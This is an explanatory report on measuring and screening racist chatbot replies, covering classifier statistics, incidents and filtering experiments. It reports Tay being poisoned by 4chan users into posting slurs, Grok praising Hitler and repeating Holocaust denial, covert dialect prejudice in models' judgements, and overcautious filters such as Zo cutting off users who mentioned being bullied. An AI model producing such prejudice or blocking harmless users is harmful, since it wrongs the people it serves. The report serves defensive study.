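In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with about 375 million tweets, everything users posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 at random in each of eight languages, and 20,000 more from each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators followed detailed guidelines to label each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral.

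On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India, and was 0.4% for English as a whole. These figures cover hatred of all kinds of groups, so the share of racist tweets must be lower. Among the hateful tweets, 66% of the German ones targeted political groups, and 41% of the Indian ones targeted religious groups, mostly Muslims.

The researchers then tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, two language models with eight billion parameters, and up to five popular open classifiers for each language. They measured average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores roughly the share of hateful texts in the set. The table gives Perspective's results as percentages.

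| Language | HateCheck | Older hate speech datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1 | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| French | 96.9 | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 96.0 | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| German | 96.0 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| Portuguese | 94.6 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| Arabic | 89.6 | 18.7 | 10.2 |

Across all models and settings, the mean score was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the older datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate performance in real use. They are right about what a moderator would experience, but much of the drop occurs because hateful texts are rare in HateDay. A random ranking would score about 0.7% on HateDay and well over 50% on HateCheck, where most texts are hateful. A classifier with the same error rates on both datasets would still score far lower on HateDay.

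The classifiers gave high scores to many tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Such tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every set, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese, and made up an average of 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each set. Some neutral tweets also scored high because they mentioned other people's hate speech. Others were replies that may have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the messages they answered.

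The pattern of missed hateful tweets is more encouraging for a racism classifier. Politics and gender were overrepresented among the tweets that the best classifiers missed, while race was underrepresented in eight of the 12 sets and religion in ten. Classifiers also did better where the groups covered by older datasets matched the groups that people attacked (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled texts had no significant link to performance. The correlation rests on only 12 points, but the result fits the earlier evidence that the variety of training data matters more than the amount.

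Tonneau and colleagues consider these classifiers too unreliable to remove posts automatically, so they calculated how many tweets human moderators would have to review. To remove more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English. At the average rate of hateful tweets, they would read about 18 tweets for each hateful one they found. If they reviewed only 1% of all tweets, they would remove 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most of the datasets.

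The classifiers date from August 2024 or earlier, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on HateCheck. The individual scores are also imprecise, because the sets contain between 31 (Kenya) and 430 (India) hateful tweets. The classifiers would make a different mix of errors on chatbot replies. Chatbots swear much less than Twitter users do, which removes the most common type of false positive, but users often ask them to explain or quote racist remarks.

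### Rates in chatbot logs

Public logs of chatbot conversations give rates of toxicity, but the share of it that is racist is unknown. *WildChat* (2024) is a log of over a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Detoxify flagged 3.91% of the chatbot's replies as toxic and OpenAI Moderation flagged 5.18%, but only 2.50% were flagged by both. Of the user messages that OpenAI Moderation flagged, 88.51% were sexual. The rest, covering violence, self-harm, hate and all other categories, made up about 0.7% of all user messages. The true figure for those categories could be somewhat higher, since a sexual message can also be hateful.

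Other logs from the same period have similar overall rates. *WildChat* also reports that OpenAI Moderation flagged 4.12% of the replies in 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of conversations with 25 models. For *ToxicChat* (2023), four researchers read a random sample of exchanges with the chatbot Vicuna from two weeks in spring 2023 and found a toxicity rate of 7.22%.

None of these rates describes chatbots in general. WildChat's service was anonymous and its address circulated on Reddit, which may have attracted people who wanted to misbehave. Small groups of users can also produce a lot of toxic text. One jailbreak prompt, Narotica, appears 3,903 times in the log but came from only 211 users. The rates also depend on the model, since the share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023.

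A newer log, *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), is less toxic. It contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. Detoxify flagged 1.6% of the replies and OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.2%. The figures were 1.4% and 2.9% for ChatGPT's replies, and 3.7% and 6.3% for Grok's. However, users chose which conversations to share, and may have left out embarrassing ones or favoured shocking ones.

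Conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66, depending on the chatbot and the classifier. A developer looking for racist replies to label will therefore probably find more of them in conversations where the user is hostile, although those conversations will also contain most of the rebuttals.

None of these studies measures racism separately, because neither classifier has a label for it. The closest measure is Detoxify's "identity attack" score, which averaged 0.0010 over the replies that Yan and colleagues tested. That average doesn't show how many replies scored high, because it would be the same if one reply in a thousand scored 1 and the rest scored 0, or if every reply scored 0.001. However, no more than about 0.2% of the replies can have scored 0.5 or higher. Detoxify probably gives low scores to most polite racism,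 so this limit applies only to open hostility.

### Why most flags are wrong when racism is rare

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, 0.1% of which are racist, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. The 0.1% rate is a guess, though it is compatible with that ceiling. The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 racist replies and 9,990 of the other 999,000, so its precision is 900 ÷ 10,890, or about 8%, and its F1 is 0.15. On a test set in which half the replies are racist, the same classifier has a precision of about 99% and an F1 of 0.94.

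If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless replies flagged) and b is the base rate, then

precision = r × b ÷ [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

The table applies this formula with recall fixed at 90%.

| Base rate | Precision if 1% of harmless replies are flagged | Precision if 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
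| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

When only 0.1% of replies are racist, a classifier's false-positive rate matters far more than its recall. At a false-positive rate of 1%, raising recall from 90% to 100% would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. To reach 90% precision, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than one in 10,000 harmless replies.

The same arithmetic explains why the share of flagged replies in a log is a poor estimate of the share that are racist. The classifier in the example flags 1.09% of replies, 11 times the true rate. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for this. If q is the share flagged, then

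b = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

which gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, the right answer. But a developer who believed that the false-positive rate was 0.95% instead of 1% would get 0.16%, and one who believed it was 1.05% would get 0.04%. Few developers know their false-positive rate that precisely.

#### Choosing a threshold

A threshold that suits a balanced test set is much too low for real traffic. If the scores are calibrated on a set in which half the replies are racist, the odds that a reply with a given score is racist are 999 times lower in traffic where 0.1% of replies are racist. A reply then has to score above 0.999 to be more likely racist than not.

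A developer may still want to flag less certain cases. If letting a racist reply through is 20 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, flagging is worthwhile whenever 20 × p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reply is racist. This means flagging replies when p is above 1/21, or about 5%, which corresponds to a score of 0.98 on the balanced set. A ratio of 20 might be reasonable if flagged replies are only lightly rewritten, but it is probably too high if they are blocked.

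#### Reviewing the flags

At 30 seconds per reply, one person would need about 91 hours to check the 10,890 flags and would find one racist reply for every 12 checked. A chatbot that writes 100 million replies a day would need more than 1,100 full-time reviewers. Human review is therefore mainly useful on a sample of the flags, to measure the classifier and collect new training examples.

A second, slower classifier can check the flags first. If it confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, 810 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones remain, which raises precision to 62%. The gain will be smaller if both classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, which may happen if they were trained on the same datasets.

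#### How many replies to label

Recall takes far more labeling to measure than precision. Labeling 400 randomly chosen flagged replies is enough to estimate a precision of 8% to within about three percentage points. But the 100 missed replies are scattered among 989,110 unflagged ones, so someone who read 10,000 unflagged replies would expect to find about one of them.

At this base rate, a developer would have to label about 140,000 randomly chosen replies to estimate a recall of 90% to within five percentage points. Sampling high-scoring replies more heavily, as described earlier, would reduce this number.

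The very low false-positive rates needed for real traffic are also hard to verify. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would make one mistake on average in a test of 10,000 harmless replies, but could easily make none or three. Similarly, a sample with no racist replies doesn't prove much about the chatbot. If 0.1% of its replies are racist, a random sample of 3,000 still has a 5% chance of containing none.

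### Public incidents

None of these rates can be estimated from public incidents. If a chatbot writes 100 million replies a day and one in a million is racist, it produces 100 racist replies a day, and a screenshot of just one can cause a scandal. Polite stereotypes rarely make the news, however common they are. But the cause of an incident is often known, so it can show whether the chatbot had no classifier, had one that failed, or had a problem that a classifier would not have helped with.

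#### Tay and Zo

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter and other services in March 2016. Tay added its conversations with users to the database it learned from. Schlesinger and colleagues recount that users of the forum 4chan exploited a security weakness to fill that database with racist talk. Within a day, Tay was posting slurs against Black people, harassing prominent women gamers and putting the word "swag" on pictures of Hitler's face.

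Accounts differ on whether Microsoft filtered Tay's text. Other bot developers thought Tay lacked even a list of blocked words, but Peter Lee of Microsoft said at the time that the company had built in a lot of filtering and had overlooked this particular kind of attack. Even a simple classifier could have caught the slurs, and it would have been even more useful for screening users' messages before Tay learned from them. A text-only classifier could not have judged the pictures. The more basic mistake was to let strangers teach Tay with too little control over what they taught it.

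Unlike Tay, its successor Zo was filtered too strictly, and the filter harmed users by cutting them off when they mentioned being bullied for being Muslim. A classifier that evaluated the whole message might have avoided this.

Zo's answer "Choctaw", to a question about the band A Tribe Called Red, had a different cause. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that Zo treated the question as one about Indigenous peoples in general and named any one it could retrieve. Until then it had done well, keeping track of the topic from several turns earlier. The word "Choctaw" alone would have given a classifier nothing to detect. Even with the whole exchange as input, the classifier would have needed training examples in which a chatbot treats different peoples as interchangeable, and public datasets probably contain very few.

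Blocking the reply also would not have given Zo any more information about the band. Schlesinger and colleagues propose a group of chatbots with different specialities, so that one could pass the conversation to another when the subject fell outside its speciality.

#### Lee Luda

The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020 and withdrew it about three weeks later. Luda had expressed disgust at lesbians and made hostile remarks about disabled people and Black people. Its replies drew on private messages between couples, which Scatter Lab had collected through a dating advice app.

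Scatter Lab apologised, and said that it had filtered out hateful expressions as it found them during months of testing. That kind of filter cannot catch a reply like "I hate them" when the group's name appears only in the user's question. A classifier that read both the question and the reply probably could. It would not have addressed Scatter Lab's other failure, using the messages without proper consent. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company in April 2021.

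#### Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI blamed a change to the code that supplied Grok's instructions, not the language model itself. The change had been active for 16 hours. The instructions were not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok answered, some of which were extremist.

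While it was deleting the posts, xAI said that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. This implies that xAI had no such screen earlier, or that the screen didn't work. Current classifiers would easily catch praise of Hitler. The insinuations would be harder to catch, because some relied on phrases that are harmless in other contexts. A classifier might therefore have prevented most of the damage, but xAI could also have prevented it by testing the new instructions on a few hundred hostile posts before using them.

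A later case would have been harder for a classifier to catch. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The reply used calm, technical language and no insults. A classifier would need to work in French and have either examples of Holocaust denial in its training data or an explicit rule about it in its policy prompt.

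#### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are machine-written answers that Google shows above its search results. On 20 August, Tangermann and Christian (2026) reported in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups* that searching for "I'm alone with an African" produced advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if the user felt unsafe. A search about an Indian gave a similar result. The same search about a Brit produced advice to offer tea and remark on the weather, according to a summary of their report in Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026). Mitra (2026) reported in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* that the search gave a harmful answer for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu".

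In a post quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, Google agreed that the results "aren't what they should be" and said the inconsistent warnings were not unique to any one group. Shopifreaks reports that Google blamed the word "alone" for triggering a safety flag. If so, a text screen was in place and helped cause the problem by reacting to a single word, much as Zo had done.

That explanation is incomplete, because all these searches contain "alone" but only some produced a warning. Chance may account for some of the difference. Mitra notes that search results vary with place, time and user, and that the language model may also pick among several possible answers. Mitra also notes that other people reported warnings about other groups. After the first report, searches about nationalities began to give neutral answers, but Shopifreaks says a search about a person from Virginia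 Beach still produced the warning. Google may therefore have corrected the answers for nationalities without fixing the flag.

The warnings are racist because people who mention an African get them and people who mention a Brit do not. No sentence in them is racist, and telling a frightened person to lock the door is good advice, so a classifier given only the answer would be right to pass it. A classifier also given the search might learn to flag a warning when the only sign of danger is somebody's nationality, but it would still classify each answer without comparing it to others.

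A more direct test is to swap the group names, as researchers do when they test classifiers, and compare the chatbot's answers. Each search has to be repeated because the answers vary. A developer would need about 50 runs for each group to detect that one group gets the warning 25% of the time and another only 5%. Testing 20 everyday phrases with 50 nationalities would then take 50,000 answers, but a program could count the warnings, so no one would need to read most of the answers.

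## Experiments that screen chatbot replies

Researchers can run the same chatbot with and without a classifier to measure how many racist replies the classifier stops and how many harmless ones it blocks. Public incidents suggest where a classifier might have helped, but they don't provide these counts.

### The screening loop

A screen works between the moment a chatbot writes a reply and the moment the user sees it:

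1. The user sends a message. The system may score it too, since hostile messages often lead to hostile replies.
2. The chatbot generates a reply, and the system holds it back.
3. The classifier scores the reply together with the earlier turns of the conversation.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the system releases the reply.
5. If the score is above it, the system sends a stock answer, changes the subject, rewrites the reply, or has the chatbot generate a new one and returns to step 3.
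6. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system sends the stock answer.

Sampling another reply after the classifier flags one gives more users a real answer, but it also gives the classifier more chances to miss a racist reply. Suppose half of a chatbot's possible replies to some question are racist, and the classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the system sends a stock answer after the first flag, 10% of users see a racist reply and 42.5% see the stock answer. If it allows four attempts, 3% see the stock answer, but 17% see a racist reply, and the system generates an average of 1.7 replies per user.

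A stock answer is therefore safer for questions that often draw racist replies. Sampling again is better for ordinary questions, where most flags are false alarms. Sampling again will not help if the classifier gives high scores to any discussion of a subject such as segregation, because every accurate answer will then score high too.

### Long replies and streaming

Averaging sentence scores can hide a single racist sentence in a long reply. If one sentence in a 20-sentence reply scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.02, the average is only 0.064. Using the highest score instead catches the sentence but produces more false positives. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 1,000 will flag about 2% of harmless 20-sentence replies. It will also flag rebuttals that quote a racist claim in one sentence and reject it in the next. A developer can reduce these errors by using the sentence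 scores only to find suspicious passages, then having a slower classifier judge each passage with the whole reply and the user's question.

Screening is harder because chatbots usually stream their replies, displaying text as they generate it. At 80 tokens per second, waiting for a complete 400-token reply before screening it delays the display by five seconds. Screening one sentence at a time shortens the wait to a fraction of a second, but the classifier must then judge a sentence such as "Some people say that Black people are lazy" before the chatbot has written the rebuttal. Displaying the text and deleting it later doesn't solve the problem, because the user may already have read it.

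Unfinished text can also mislead a classifier. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) notes that cutting text off at a fixed length can split a word and leave a fragment that looks vulgar. It also reports that automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings on longer texts. A screen that checks replies as they are generated should therefore wait for complete sentences, and preferably stay a sentence or two behind the chatbot.

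Repeated checks also take more computation. If a reply has 16 sentences of 25 tokens and the classifier rereads it from the start after each sentence, it reads 3,400 tokens instead of the 400 it would read in a single check at the end. A guard model that reads from left to right can avoid most of this work by storing its earlier calculations. A classifier like RoBERTa can't reuse its calculations this way, because each new word changes how it represents the words before it.

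### A screened chatbot in 2020

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook tested a classifier that checked both users' messages and the replies of the company's chatbot, BlenderBot. When the classifier flagged either, the system proposed a new topic, chosen at random from 1,087 that the researchers considered safe. The system added this proposal to the conversation history so that the chatbot could respond naturally to the user's next message.

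Researchers collected the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset to train a better classifier. Crowd workers held 14-turn conversations with chatbots, tried to provoke offensive replies, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people checked the labels. The dataset has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive. The chatbots wrote a third of the offensive messages.

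On held-out messages from these conversations, a classifier trained on older data reached an F1 of 60.7%. Adding the new data raised this to 78.3% when the classifier saw only the latest message and to 80.8% when it also saw earlier ones. Training on examples of chatbots under provocation therefore improved F1 much more than showing the classifier earlier messages did.

The researchers then tested complete chatbots on 180 hostile conversations, and three people judged each reply. In a separate test, people read ordinary conversations with a screened and an unscreened chatbot and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to at length.

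| Classifier used as a screen | Safe replies in hostile conversations | Readers who preferred the screened chatbot | Changes of subject in ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Dinan and colleagues' 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| New classifier, older data | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| New classifier with Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Sensitive topics only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
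| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

Only the 37% result differs significantly from an even split. The classifier for sensitive topics changed the subject whenever someone raised politics, religion, drugs, medical advice or sex, and readers found that chatbot less engaging. The classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue stopped more offensive replies than the other single classifiers and interrupted far fewer ordinary conversations. A better classifier can therefore avoid much of the supposed trade-off between safety and engagingness.

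Screening also worked better than the alternatives. Banning listed words during generation only reduced the share of replies that a separate classifier flagged from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another, because the chatbot produced offensive sentences from permitted words. The researchers also trained versions of the chatbot to change the subject by themselves. The best version gave safe replies 78.3% of the time.

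The 94.4% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the test conversations were collected in the same exercise as the training data. It covers every kind of offensiveness, so the figure for racism alone could be higher or lower. It also measures only whether a reply is inoffensive. When a user called old people gross, the screened chatbot proposed talking about the musician Gary Numan, which was inoffensive but did not address the prejudice. A user who repeated a racist insult while asking for advice could have received a similar reply, which would be as unhelpful as Zo's refusals.

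### Side effects on minority dialects and subjects

Welbl and colleagues tested repeated sampling on a language model that continues a given text. Their system generated up to four continuations and released the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none met that threshold. They graded the released continuations with a different classifier, Perspective. The share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 5%. For toxic openings, the share fell from 87% to 31%.

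They also tried filtering the training data. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents and made the model worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially text about minority ethnic groups and text in African American English. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and that filters remove a disproportionate share of it.

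Screening replies seemed much fairer by the same measure, but the measure can hide a serious bias. Welbl and colleagues used the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gives each token. They proved that a reply filter can raise this loss only slightly:

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) ÷ n

Here ε is the smallest chance that the filter lets a text through, and n is the number of tokens in the text. A filter that blocked 99 out of 100 passages about some ethnic group would have ε = 0.01. On 50-token passages, the loss would rise by at most 4.6 ÷ 50, or about 0.09. A developer should therefore count how many harmless replies about each group the filter blocks.

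*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods of reducing toxicity in GPT-2's output. One method generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English. Crowd workers compared the results with those of the unmodified model. With all four methods, quality was lower for prompts in African American English, and the continuations were especially likely to go off topic.

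The researchers blame training labels that link the dialect and the names of minority groups to toxicity. If a classifier has learned that link, choosing the reply it scores as least toxic out of ten means choosing the one least like the user's language. Releasing the first reply that passes a reasonable threshold should do less damage.

GPT-2 often wrote nonsense even without a filter, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how large they would be in current chatbots. The same cause could affect current chatbots, though, because developers still train classifiers on labels with the same faults.

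### Newer chatbots and guard models

Current chatbots write much less hateful text for a screen to catch. In Becker and colleagues' replication of HateBench, GPT-5-nano received 1,836 requests and wrote nothing hateful. It gave 315 harmless answers, and 306 of the requests plainly asked for something neutral or positive about a group. These totals are consistent with a model that answers harmless requests and refuses nearly everything else, but they cannot confirm it. A separate filter may still be useful, because Becker and colleagues cite evaluations in which complete systems with one were harder to misuse than the language model alone.

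As racist replies become rarer, a larger share of the replies a screen blocks are blocked wrongly. Even politely worded text can be wrongly flagged. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) divided harmless comments by whether they contained an offensive term, then had GPT-4o judge their toxicity. GPT-4o was less likely to flag comments without such terms, but they still made up roughly half of its false positives. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which compares four guard models with six general-purpose models, two of the general-purpose models flagged a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing.

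The errors most relevant to race-talk involve slurs and quotation. Chance and Chang reported that Llama Guard 3 flagged texts containing the n-word at some of its highest rates, even when the use was reclaimed. Wang and Song found that newer models misclassified rebuttals that quote hate about equally often for each targeted group. A developer who checked only for differences between groups would therefore miss these errors, which could block a chatbot's rebuttals of racism, whichever group it targets.

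Dialect also remains a problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 20 messages, each written in both African American English and standard English. Eighteen models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. A screen built on such a model might block more replies to people who write in that dialect.

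These tests ran the models on separate texts outside a chatbot, so they show which errors are likely but not how often users would encounter them. A developer can find out by sending the chatbot several thousand harmless questions about race and having people read every reply that the screen blocks.

### When the filter also grades the result

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, 100 of them racist. A classifier flags 60 of the racist replies, mostly insults, and 100 harmless ones, and the system blocks all 160. If the developer uses the same classifier to grade the 9,840 released replies, it flags none of them, but human readers would find 40 racist replies, perhaps mostly polite stereotypes. The score also omits the 100 wrongful blocks, because the classifier counts them as correct.

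A second classifier may not help much. If it learned from similar data, it might miss 35 of the same 40 replies and find only five. For this reason, Xu, Ju and colleagues avoided grading their screened chatbots automatically. They reasoned that a chatbot graded by its own filter would look perfect, and that a grade from any other classifier would depend largely on how similar that classifier was to the filter.

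Hartmann and colleagues describe a longer version of the same circular evaluation. Researchers trained models on Perspective's scores, tested them against Perspective, and then used Perspective to grade language models built with those labels. A model that had learned Perspective's errors could score well because the grades contained the same errors.

Automatic grading also becomes less reliable as a filter improves. Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong filtering, human raters considered most of the continuations scoring above 0.75 on Perspective harmless. In the output of their most strictly filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The filtering had removed much of the real toxicity, so a larger share of the high scores were false positives.

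The grader's bias can even create an apparent difference between groups. Perspective's scores made this filtered model appear more likely to produce toxic text after openings in African American English than after white-aligned ones (22% against 14%). Human raters found no clear difference in 100 continuations per dialect, with average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04.

Developers can fix this by having people label replies from before the screening step, without telling them what the classifier decided. The sample should include both blocked and released replies, each chosen with a known probability, so that the developer can estimate how often the classifier blocks acceptable replies and how often it releases racist ones. The labels must also be independent of the training data's assumptions about what counts as racist. If the guidelines for both exclude flattering stereotypes, the graders will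 overlook the same replies as the classifier.

### Prejudice that no single reply reveals

Even perfect labels for every reply would miss some racism. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge the same content spoken in different dialects. They gave 12 versions of language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English or standard English and asked about the writer without mentioning race. Some tests used 2,019 tweets with translations, so that the two versions had the same meaning but one might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". Other tests used unrelated tweets in each dialect.

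For each adjective, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave it after the two versions. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.012 after the African American English version and 0.010 after the standard one, the log ratio is ln(0.012 ÷ 0.010) = 0.18. A positive average over many pairs shows that the model associates the word with the dialect, even if it never writes the word and a screen therefore has nothing to flag.

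When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but the adjectives they associated most strongly with African American English were all negative. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant had already been found guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

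Training on human feedback did not solve the problem. GPT-3.5, which had received such training, gave more favourable adjectives for African Americans than GPT-3, which had not (1.05 against 0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2), but the adjectives for the dialect scored about −1.1 for both models. The feedback process may itself be biased. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score possible replies during training, agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on text in African American English. They also steered conversations towards standard English even when the user wrote in the dialect.

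#### Later tests

Newer models still show the prejudice. Törnberg also had the 19 models judge 15 short self-introductions in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. Sixteen also rated the writer as less intelligent. The gap was larger for "professional tone", at 77.4 points, but some of that may reflect employers' conventional expectations, which do not explain the lower intelligence ratings. The sample was small, and Törnberg wrote the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so real writing might produce smaller gaps.

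The same models rated applicants with Black names slightly higher on hireability, by 3.1 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of discrimination that auditors most often look for. A developer who tested only names would conclude that the chatbot was fair, or biased in favour of Black applicants.

Dialect prejudice can increase when a model compares the two dialects directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets in the two dialects for 12 traits, first separately and then in pairs. When DeepSeek-V3 saw both versions together, the average difference between its ratings, measured in standard deviations, grew by 52%. Some other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase. The researchers also trained one Llama model to give both versions the rating it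 had originally given the standard one. This reduced the gap for about half the traits but widened it for others, including intelligence.

Style seems to matter less when a model has real facts to consider. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models and a third system that outputs probabilities decide on consumer complaints, each rewritten in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, education levels and social classes. On new complaints, the rates at which groups received money differed by at most 0.5 percentage points, and the systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style. Priest did not test race or African American English, so these results do not contradict the others, but they suggest that a trial with one tweet as evidence exaggerates the effect of style on ordinary decisions.

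#### Comparing many replies

Priest also found that two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases. Most of this variation was unrelated to the group whose style the text imitated, so a single pair with different outcomes is weak evidence that the style caused the difference.

Testing many pairs of statements can separate prejudice from chance. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs, each with one version in African American English and one in standard English, and convicts only one of the two speakers in 174 pairs. If dialect made no difference, each dialect's speaker would be the one convicted in about 87 of these. If it is instead the speaker of African American English in 120 pairs and the speaker of standard English in 54, the conviction rates differ by 6.6 percentage points, and chance would almost never produce so uneven a split. As with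 Google's warnings about Africans, a classifier could still correctly label all 2,000 verdicts "not racist", because any one of the convictions might be reasonable.

A developer whose chatbot gives advice on jobs, housing or legal disputes should run this kind of comparison alongside the screen. It needs the same request in both dialects, and speakers of African American English should check that the meaning is unchanged. It also needs an outcome that a program can measure, such as the salary the chatbot suggests or whether it advises the user to appeal.

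## Experiments that rewrite racist replies

A system that detects a racist reply can change it instead of blocking it. Some methods make racist words less likely at each step while the chatbot is writing. Others edit the finished reply.

### Steering the choice of each word

Before a language model writes a word, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, adjusted the logits with two extra language models, an "expert" trained on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits from the chatbot's own model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

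P̃ = softmax(z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻))

This is the same as multiplying each token's original probability by (P⁺ ÷ P⁻)^α, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The developer chooses α, which sets how strongly the output is steered.

Suppose a chatbot has written "People from that country are" and only three words can follow. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | Chatbot's model | Expert | Anti-expert | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 2 |
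|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| diverse | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| often | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

With α = 2, "lazy" gets 0.50 × (0.20 ÷ 0.60)² = 0.056, while the other two words get 1.875 and 0.45, so "lazy" has about 2% of the total.

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 with α = 2 and had it continue 10,000 harmless sentence openings 25 times each. Steering reduced the share of openings that led to at least one continuation Perspective scored as toxic from 52% to 13%. An earlier method, GeDi, which uses a language model as a classifier to score every possible next token, reached 22% and produced much less fluent text. PPLM, another earlier method, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal numbers as it writes, and made almost no difference.

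Human raters noticed a smaller improvement. When they compared single continuations, they chose the steered one as less toxic 10 percentage points more often than the unsteered one, and found the two equally fluent. A small gap is unsurprising because most single continuations were harmless even without steering.

The method needs little labelled text. An expert and anti-expert trained on a much smaller dataset, with only about 650 toxic comments, reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. The anti-expert in the experiment had learned overt toxicity, so it would probably do little to stop a chatbot from calling Asian employees "wonderfully hard-working". A developer could try training another anti-expert on a small set of polite stereotypes.

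Steering could also make a chatbot misquote people. If the chatbot is telling a user "Your manager said that Black people are lazy", the anti-expert may still give "lazy" a higher probability than the expert does, and steering may then replace the word. The experiment used short continuations of harmless openings, so it is weak evidence about this risk.

### Editing a finished reply

An editing system starts with the screening loop described earlier. A classifier flags the reply, and the system locates the offending words or sentences. A language model then rewrites them, and the classifier scores the new version before the user sees it.

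The main difficulty is deciding what the rewrite should preserve. Take the invented reply "Asian drivers are bloody awful":

| Edit | Result | Rude | Racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asian drivers are bloody awful. | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the swear word | Asian drivers are awful. | Somewhat | Yes |
| Soften the wording | Asian drivers tend to be less skilled. | No | Yes |
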